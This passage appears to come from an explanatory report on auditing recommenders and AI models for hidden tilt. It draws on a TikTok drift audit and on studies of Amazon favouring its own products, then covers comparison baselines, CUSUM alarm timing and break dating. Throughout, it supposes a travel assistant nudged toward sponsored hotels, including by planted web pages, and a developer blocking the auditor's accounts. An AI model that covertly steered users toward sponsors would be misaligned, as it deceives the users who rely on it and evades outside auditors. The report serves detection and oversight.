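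Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, looked for gradual drift directly. They followed 68 accounts for up to 16 days each, and a language model chose which videos each account watched and liked. Among the accounts interested in US politics, the balance between left and right did not drift in the feeds of those that watched only one side. The feeds of four accounts that watched both sides in January 2026 moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 in nine days, on a scale from −1 (every political video opposes right-wing politics) to +1 (every political video supports it).

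The share of left-leaning videos rose from 85% to 90%, the same five-point rise as in the hotel example. This is weak evidence that TikTok pushed anyone to the left. Pecher and colleagues say that events in the United States may explain the rise, and that an audit would have to run for months to measure long-term drift. The p-value for the overall preference for left-leaning videos was about 10⁻²², but a rank test that counted each of the four accounts once could not produce a p-value that small.

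Feedback could also cause the drift. If 85% of the political videos in a feed lean left and the account likes all of them, most of its likes go to left-leaning videos. The recommender may then offer more of them, though nobody intended it to. An assistant with a memory could drift in a similar way if it suggested group A a little more often after each booking. The auditor can distinguish feedback from a change in the assistant itself by running long-lived accounts alongside new ones. If only the long-lived accounts drift, personalisation is the more likely cause.

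### Amazon's own products

Political audits can't easily show who gains from a tilt in recommendations. Amazon sells its own brands alongside those of other companies, so it clearly gains when its own rank higher. Farronato, Fradkin and Mackay, in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products, and this boost was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products get.

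Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, analysed more than 8 million search results from 22 national Amazon sites. After adjusting for a few product characteristics, Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher on average, a large advantage compared with those of 142 other popular brands. Soon after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, which subjected it to stricter rules, the advantage shrank from 30 places to 20, while the positions of other major brands did not change. A high ranking alone doesn't prove favouritism, because shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons that the data don't capture, but a sudden change in ranking is harder to explain that way.

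Amazon's products probably didn't become less appealing worldwide in one month while other brands stayed the same, so the fall suggests that at least part of their earlier advantage was Amazon's choice. Researchers who only monitor changes normally can't detect a bias that was there from the start, but they can sometimes detect its removal. An auditor of an assistant should therefore also look for falls in a suspected sponsor's share, especially when a regulator opens an investigation or a newspaper publishes a story.

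The cause of the fall is less certain than its date. In a later version, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024), Waldfogel places the change in October 2023 and connects it with scrutiny in both the United States and Europe. As with the events of July 13, the date fits two explanations. This matters for judging which law worked, but less to shoppers, since either explanation implies that Amazon responded to pressure.

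Waldfogel also found that about three quarters of the change came from which products appeared in the results, and the rest from the order of the products that stayed. An auditor who compared only the positions of those remaining products would have missed most of the change. This is a reason to record which hotels disappear from the travel assistant's answers, as well as which one comes first.

### Choosing a comparison for an assistant

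To allow for news about hotels, an auditor can send the same questions to another company's assistant and compare group A's share in the two. Forty good new hotels should raise group A's share in both assistants, while a commission paid to one developer should raise it only in that developer's assistant. This is better than subtracting the share of a similar group B in the same assistant, because an assistant that names group A more often has fewer mentions left for group B, which changes the share being subtracted.

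The comparison slows detection because the second assistant's answers also vary by chance. If both start at 20%, subtracting one share from the other doubles the variance. With one false alarm per million pairs of answers, a CUSUM on the difference would take about 1,900 pairs to detect a move to 25%, compared with 1,070 answers for a single assistant. Detecting a move to 21% would take about 26 days instead of 15. Ruling out many innocent explanations seems worth the delay, but it makes sense to also keep the faster single-assistant chart and use the difference to interpret its alarms.

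Some steering would affect both assistants, for example if a sponsor paid both developers or planted web pages that both assistants read. The assistants may also pick up real news at different speeds, which would produce a temporary gap. Questions about unrelated subjects, like the recipes on TikTok, would help identify outages and changes in writing style, but not good news that concerns only group A.

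### Dating a break and raising an alarm

Graham and Andrejevic dated the break using 15 weeks of data from after it. A live monitor has to decide from a few observations, which could be enough for a change as large as the one they found. Suppose posts are independent and the natural logarithm of their views has a standard deviation of 1. With one false alarm per 10,000 posts, a CUSUM tuned to the size of Musk's increase would detect it after about 20 posts, and the 57% rise in the comparison accounts after about 60. The alarms would have come quickly, but all the accounts would have triggered them within a short time of each other, during the biggest news story of the year.

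If a researcher looks back over a series and picks the date with the largest difference between "before" and "after", an ordinary significance test at that date will give false positives too often. When the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the difference has to reach almost three standard errors instead of two to be significant at the 5% level. The higher threshold hardly matters when views more than double, but many apparent breaks in an assistant's answers will be much smaller.

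A live monitor also depends on uninterrupted access. X has restricted researchers' access to its data since Musk took over, and Graham and Andrejevic could not be sure that they had captured every post. A constant share of missing posts would do little harm, but a change in that share can look like a change in the platform. An auditor of an assistant should therefore also chart failed requests and blocked accounts. If a developer begins to block the auditor's accounts in the week that group A's share starts to rise, the loss of data is a reason to investigate.
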